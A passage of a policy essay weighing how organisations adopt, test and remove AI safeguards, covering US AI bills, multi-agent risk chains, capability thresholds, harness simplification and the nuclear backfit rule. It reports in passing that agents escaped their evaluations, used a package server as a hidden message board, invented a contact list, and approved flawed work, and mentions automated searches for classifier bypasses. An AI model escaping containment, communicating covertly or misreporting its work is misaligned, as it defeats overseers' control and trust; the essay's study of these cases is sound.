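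Those incidents then strengthened the case. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls them "harbingers" of larger threats. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cite the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as grounds for binding federal standards, and say it should now be clear that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks. The incidents are good evidence that agents can get past their limits and that companies can be slow to respond, but the claim of catastrophic risk still depends on a forecast about more capable models.

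*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

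| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | It could withhold the approval that a developer needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | It could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and models would have to meet government standards |
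| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would not need a licence | It would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

None of the four would make the government wait for documented harm. They differ mainly in who has to prove what. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer cannot release a model until it obtains approval, so missing evidence delays the release. Anthropic's draft lets the release go ahead in that case.

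The original FRONTIER Act also tried to limit the burden on small firms by making duties depend on the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. This reduces the risk of entrenching large companies, but it is open to Newsom's objection that a smaller developer's model could be just as dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, before anyone has documented a disaster from either. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect, a delay Hashim regards as the bill's biggest problem. Under the decision rule, the delay makes sense only if Congress expects to learn or prepare enough during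 it to outweigh the chance of a serious loss.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go further still. His bill would permanently ban AI superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Since nobody has documented harm from a superintelligence, the case for the ban has to rest on forecasts and on what less capable systems have done. A permanent ban also commits the government about as firmly as a policy can, although a later Congress could repeal it.

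The idea behind Anthropic's draft is sound, because blocking a model is expensive and the company deserves a hearing, but the standard looks too high. Suppose that blocking a release would cost $500 million and eliminate the risk of a $10 billion loss. Under the decision rule, blocking would be justified if the probability of that loss were above 5%. If a court took "imminent" to mean more likely than not, the government would need to show a probability above 50%, and the company would hold much of the evidence. Even people with full access can misjudge such evidence, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June.

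## How do organisations choose safeguards in advance and remove old ones?

A team that adopts a safeguard before anything has gone wrong still needs a reason that others can check. It can describe step by step how the failure would happen, or show that a model has become capable of causing the harm. Organisations now do both. They have more trouble removing safeguards, especially when the harm is so rare that nobody can tell whether a safeguard is still preventing it.

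### Tracing a safeguard to a chain of causes

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, map out chains of causes for systems in which several agents affect each other. They wrote this framework at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. Each chain starts with a risk factor, a condition that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. A mechanism turns the risk factor into a failure mode, which is a specific way for the system to go wrong. A prevention control interrupts the chain before the failure, and a recovery control limits the harm afterwards. (Davis and colleagues use "control" more narrowly, for safeguards that act after an agent's mistake.)

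In one example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a second agent, which makes the booking.

| Link in the chain | Booking example |
|---|---|
| Risk factor | The agents send each other free-form text |
| Mechanism | The message omits the departure airport and cabin class, so the booking agent assumes an executive leaving from head office |
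| Failure mode | The two agents understand the request differently |
| Consequence | A business-class flight from the wrong airport |
| Prevention control | A structured handoff: the chatbot fills in a form, and the booking agent asks for more information if a field is empty |
| Recovery control | A log of what each agent inferred, so that someone can find the bad assumption |

The booking example is invented, but this kind of failure is well documented. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. GitHub's engineers blamed such failures on "missing structure, not model capability". Barrak studied a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

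This evidence supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. Some agents in Cemri and colleagues' study withheld information or didn't ask for clarification, and a form with compulsory fields should help with both. Others drifted from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning, which a form seems less likely to fix. A form also can't show whether an entry is a fact or a guess. If the chatbot fills in the head office's airport because most travellers leave from there, the form will be complete even if the booking is wrong. A company could measure the benefit cheaply by running a few hundred test requests with and without the form and counting the mistakes.

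A team can use causal chains to learn from other people's failures when its own system has the same risk factor. This can work better than looking for systems with a similar purpose, which might have missed the danger from PocketOS's token.

An organisation can also use the chain to decide when to remove a safeguard. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervising agent should shut down any agents it has launched. A company that stops letting agents launch others no longer needs this rule, and it doesn't have to wait years to know that. It does need to test that its agents can no longer launch others, because agents can find uses for a system that nobody planned. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a package server as a message board.

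However, people can construct many plausible chains. Reid and colleagues list ten risk factors for systems that one organisation runs and nine more for systems that several organisations share, and they call both lists selective. Most of these risk factors lead to more than one failure mode, and most failure modes have several possible controls. A chain shows that a safeguard is relevant, but the framework leaves each organisation to decide whether the failure is likely and severe enough to justify the burden of preventing it.

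Some controls also work only partly in practice. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models from different sources so that they don't share the same blind spots, but acknowledge that this can weaken a cascade of errors without preventing it. One such cascade occurred in a mixed group in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

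### When other organisations' agents are involved

A company can require its own agents to use a form, but not anyone else's. Reid and colleagues therefore divide systems into three tiers by which rules all their agents share. The table applies these tiers to handoffs.

| Tier | Who can set rules for handoffs | Available safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation | A compulsory form | An agent fills a field with a guess |
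| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | The members together, or a platform | A shared form, agreed definitions, joint tests and a way to settle disputes | Two agents interpret the same field differently |
| Open: no common authority | Nobody | Treating every message as untrusted, and voluntary standards | The other agent ignores the standard or lies |

In an example of the federated tier, a buyer's agent orders coffee, giving the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have used the form correctly. The buyer cannot fix this alone, because the two companies have to agree on units and date formats. They may also have to agree before either can drop that safeguard.

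A company can move to a different tier without deciding to. If it builds a service agent to talk to people and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't govern. The original causal chain may then be incomplete, even though nobody has changed the company's software.

Assessing every risk in advance can also stop a project. Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk assessors want a full list of a system's activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Many such agents never leave the experimental stage. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent may do until an assessor can approve it, which makes the agent safer but less useful.

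### Tying safeguards to what a model can do

Developers of the most capable models also use capability thresholds, which link a measured ability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels, specified the protections each one required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level.

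The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High from Critical capability. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. For a model with Critical capability, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

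On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that the model met the threshold, the first time OpenAI had given a model this designation. As under the MONITOR Act, OpenAI treated missing evidence as a reason for caution, and its safeguards began more than three weeks before it was sure it needed them.

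OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face breach at the same time, so it is hard to tell which safeguards came from the threshold. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the 7 August finding led the company to extend its new monitoring from Astra's training and evaluations to all of the model's work with tools. Astra had played no part in the breach, so this extension traces to a measured capability.

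The monitoring is expensive. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. A significant number of Astra workloads were also still on hold on 18 August.

A threshold can be set in the wrong place. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but the breach happened during testing, before the framework's deployment condition would apply. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to deploy, so the framework would have required safeguards during development only at a Critical rating. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage, starting with sandboxes during research.

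### Thresholds that depend on forecasts

Cyber capability is relatively easy to test, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to measure. A company reaches it when AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify in April that this meant the pace of progress rather than the productivity of researchers. If researchers became twice as productive but ran short of computing power, progress might speed up by much less.

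In February, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That was sensible, because the measurement was no longer conclusive and an unnecessary report does little harm.

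By November, Anthropic was relying on a forecast to judge whether it had met the current threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company determined that it had, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing covers where the company's research is heading.

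Acting on a forecast gives a company time to build safeguards that may take months. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can repeat a test of hacking ability. On the ladder of evidence, the November determination is closer to argument than to a test result, and Anthropic would need to publish its reasoning for others to judge it.

Thresholds also change. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and is the ninth version in under three years (Anthropic, 2026). In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger it was worried about. Such revisions matter for removal because newer models are rarely less capable than older ones, so a safeguard tied to a threshold is likely to stay until the developer moves the threshold. The developer might move it because it measured the wrong thing or because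 the safeguard had become inconvenient. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

### Removing parts of a harness

The clearest published example of removal comes from Anthropic's work on coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets, which cleared the context and gave a fresh agent notes on the work so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Deciding to remove the resets was easy because the engineers knew exactly which behaviour to look for.

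An engineer at Anthropic then had to simplify a more complicated harness for building whole applications. In this harness, a planner expanded a short request into a specification, and a generator wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application, and a sprint failed if the result fell below a set standard.

The first version of the harness used Opus 4.5. Using it to build a program for making retro video games cost more than 20 times as much as giving a single agent the same request. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game did not respond to the player. The full harness produced a working game with minor flaws.

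The engineer first cut the harness back radically while adding some new ideas. The result performed worse than the original, and it was hard to tell which of the removed parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the model's improvements gave the engineer another reason to simplify.

| Component | Why the harness had it | Decision with Opus 4.6 |
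|---|---|---|
| Sprints | Earlier models needed large jobs broken into pieces | Removed |
| Planner | Without it, the generator built applications with fewer features | Kept |
| Evaluator | Agents praised their own flawed work and left features unfinished | Kept, but moved to the end of the run |

Without sprints, the generator worked coherently on a music production program for more than two hours. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. For example, users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button did not capture sound. The engineer concluded that the evaluator was worth using on tasks the model could not do reliably alone, but unnecessary on easier ones.

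This is weak evidence of how much each part contributed. The two applications were different, so we can't tell from their costs how much removing the sprints saved. The model had also changed, and the evaluator's schedule changed when the sprints were removed. The same person designed the harness and judged the results.

A team could also remove a component too soon. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times. A team that tested the early version might have concluded that evaluators were useless, when this one needed better instructions.

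Weak evidence is enough for decisions like these. If removing the sprints had been a mistake, the engineer would have had a worse music program and could have put them back the next day.

### Why rare harm is different

That method doesn't work well for a safeguard against a rare disaster. By the rule of three, a team that removed such a safeguard would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster to rule out a disaster rate above one in 10,000. Those runs would cost $3.7 million at $124 each, and a single disaster during them could cost more than that.

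A team that removes a safeguard and simply waits for failures learns even less. In the earlier risk model, going from two safeguards to one raises the yearly risk of failure from 0.28% to 1.05%, but the chance of five years without a failure falls only from 99% to 95%. Five years without a failure would therefore give the team almost no evidence about whether the removal was safe. Customers or strangers who never agreed to the experiment may bear the extra risk.

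Removing safeguards one at a time can also mislead a team when the safeguards back each other up. At PocketOS, either a narrower token or a deletion delay could have saved the database. In a system with both, switching off either one would appear harmless, so a careless team might conclude that it needed neither. The team has to retest the remaining safeguards after each removal.

Records of what a safeguard blocks are better evidence for keeping it than for removing it. If a permission check stopped 12 deletion commands last year, it is clearly doing something, although another safeguard might have stopped them too. If it stopped none, the agents may have improved, another safeguard may be acting first, or the check may be broken.

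### Testing a safeguard while it stays in place

With fault injection, a team causes a failure on purpose, under controlled conditions, instead of waiting for one to happen. For systems with several agents, Reid and colleagues suggest corrupting messages, delaying responses and making some agents unavailable, then measuring whether the fault spreads. For human review, they suggest planting known errors or replaying near misses among the usual requests. A team can also give some reviewers plenty of time to examine past cases, then compare what they find with what reviewers caught under their normal workload.

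These tests could help an organisation decide whether to remove a safeguard. Suppose Railway began requiring a second person to approve any deletion of production storage, and wanted to know whether it still needed its 48-hour delay. It could build a copy of the system with dummy databases and no delay, and plant 300 mistaken deletion requests among the approvers' normal work. If they rejected all 300, they would probably miss fewer than 1% of such requests. With ten such mistakes a year in real use, Railway would expect to lose at most one database per decade without the delay. Since the delay is only a small burden, the company might reasonably keep it.

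A test like this measures how often the remaining safeguards miss a failure. To measure how often the failure occurs, the company needs logs of real requests. The approvers also must not know which requests are false, or they will pay more attention than usual.

Automated attacks can test safeguards while they stay in place, including those a company would never switch off. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026 to build an internal system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic compared the new system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

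Simulated incidents can only include faults that engineers think of, so a test may miss the same dangers that the original designers missed. A test can also become a real incident, as it did when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out of their evaluations. The copy of the system used for the test therefore needs its own safeguards, including network isolation that someone has checked.

Organisations can also remove safeguards in stages. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a limited range of actions, then expanding as confidence grows. A company could remove an approval step in a similar way, starting with actions that are easy to undo. The early stages produce some evidence at low risk, although a good record on reversible actions may not predict how an agent will handle irreversible ones.

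### Review dates and named owners

These tests will happen only if someone is required to run them. A review date forces a decision only if the organisation settles in advance what happens when the date passes and nobody has acted. A minor rule can lapse, but a safeguard against severe harm should stay in place so that a missed review doesn't expose customers to that harm. The following table shows how a team might set these defaults.

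| Safeguard | How to test whether it is still needed | If nobody decides by the review date |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder to use a particular package manager | Delete it and run ordinary tasks | It lapses |
| An evaluator agent for code | Compare easy and hard tasks with and without it | It stays for hard tasks only |
| Human approval of risky commands | Plant dangerous commands, with and without the approval step, in a copy of the system | It stays |
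| A delay on deleting databases | Attempt deletions in a copy with the delay turned off | It stays |
| Network isolation for dangerous tests | Attempt escapes under supervision without removing the isolation | It stays, and removal needs senior approval |

For agents, it is often better to review safeguards after specific events than on fixed dates. A new model, tool or permission can suddenly change a risk, and so can a partner that starts using its own agents. The Anthropic engineer recommends re-examining a harness whenever a new model arrives, to remove parts that no longer help and add parts that make new work possible.

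Frequent reviews also have drawbacks. Anthropic's original policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. It finished one round three days late because its teams wanted to improve the tests. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A team that reviews every safeguard monthly will probably end up approving the whole list without reading it.

Each safeguard also needs an owner. Reid and colleagues want a named, accountable person for each agent, and suggest attaching responsibility to roles such as the owner of a system or a control. Responsibility attached to a role is more durable because people change jobs. The owner should be able to see why the safeguard was originally added and have the authority to test it.

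However, owners have more to lose than to gain from removing a safeguard. Colleagues may not notice the few minutes a day they save when a useless check is removed, but everyone will ask who removed a check if an accident soon follows. This may help explain why the organisations in the research on safety clutter found it easier to add activities than to remove them. One remedy is to have the owner present the test results to someone burdened by the safeguard, and to record both people's opinions. The record protects an owner who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

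### The nuclear backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its backfit rule decades ago to deal with a related problem. Engineers keep thinking of ways to make nuclear plants safer during the many years the plants run, and each new requirement can mean an expensive change to a plant that already has a licence.

Under the version it adopted in 1988, the commission can generally require a change to an existing plant only if an analysis shows that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public or national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Before requiring a change, the commission must also analyse how making the plant more complex would affect safety, including how the change would interact with existing requirements.

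The rule doesn't require a documented accident. It also exempts changes that a plant needs to comply with existing requirements or to ensure adequate protection of the public. The commission cannot reject these changes on grounds of cost. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version in 1987 because its wording could have allowed the commission to consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required.

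The dispute over filtered vents shows how hard it can be to apply the cost test to rare disasters. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission's staff recommended filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas from certain types of reactor. The benefits the staff could quantify did not justify the cost, so they relied partly on broader arguments, such as the value of another layer of defence. The commissioners required stronger vents in 2013 but decided two years later not to require filters. People who distrust estimates of very small probabilities can see that decision as either sensible restraint or a failure to learn from an accident.

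For AI agents, the rule suggests keeping a short list of protections that don't have to pass a cost test. The list might include isolation for agents practising attacks, a reliable way to stop them, and a ban on any single credential that can destroy both a database and its backups. Anyone proposing another safeguard would have to show what it adds to the existing ones and how much of a burden it would be to run. A reproducible failure, a well-supported causal chain or a measured capability would each be strong evidence.

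The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can use detailed models of how a plant might fail, and a plant changes slowly, whereas a company may replace its agent's model before it has finished analysing the old one. The cost test also depends on what counts as adequate protection. Security staff could avoid the test by putting any measure they favour on the protected list, while product managers in control of the list might leave out something essential. Someone who neither proposed the safeguard nor has to meet the product deadline should decide whether it belongs on the list.

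The backfit rule also applies mainly to new requirements, so an old one can remain long after the reasons for it have gone. A company can fix this by asking at each review whether a safeguard would pass the rule's test if someone proposed it today. If it wouldn't, and it isn't on the protected list, its owner should have to justify keeping it.
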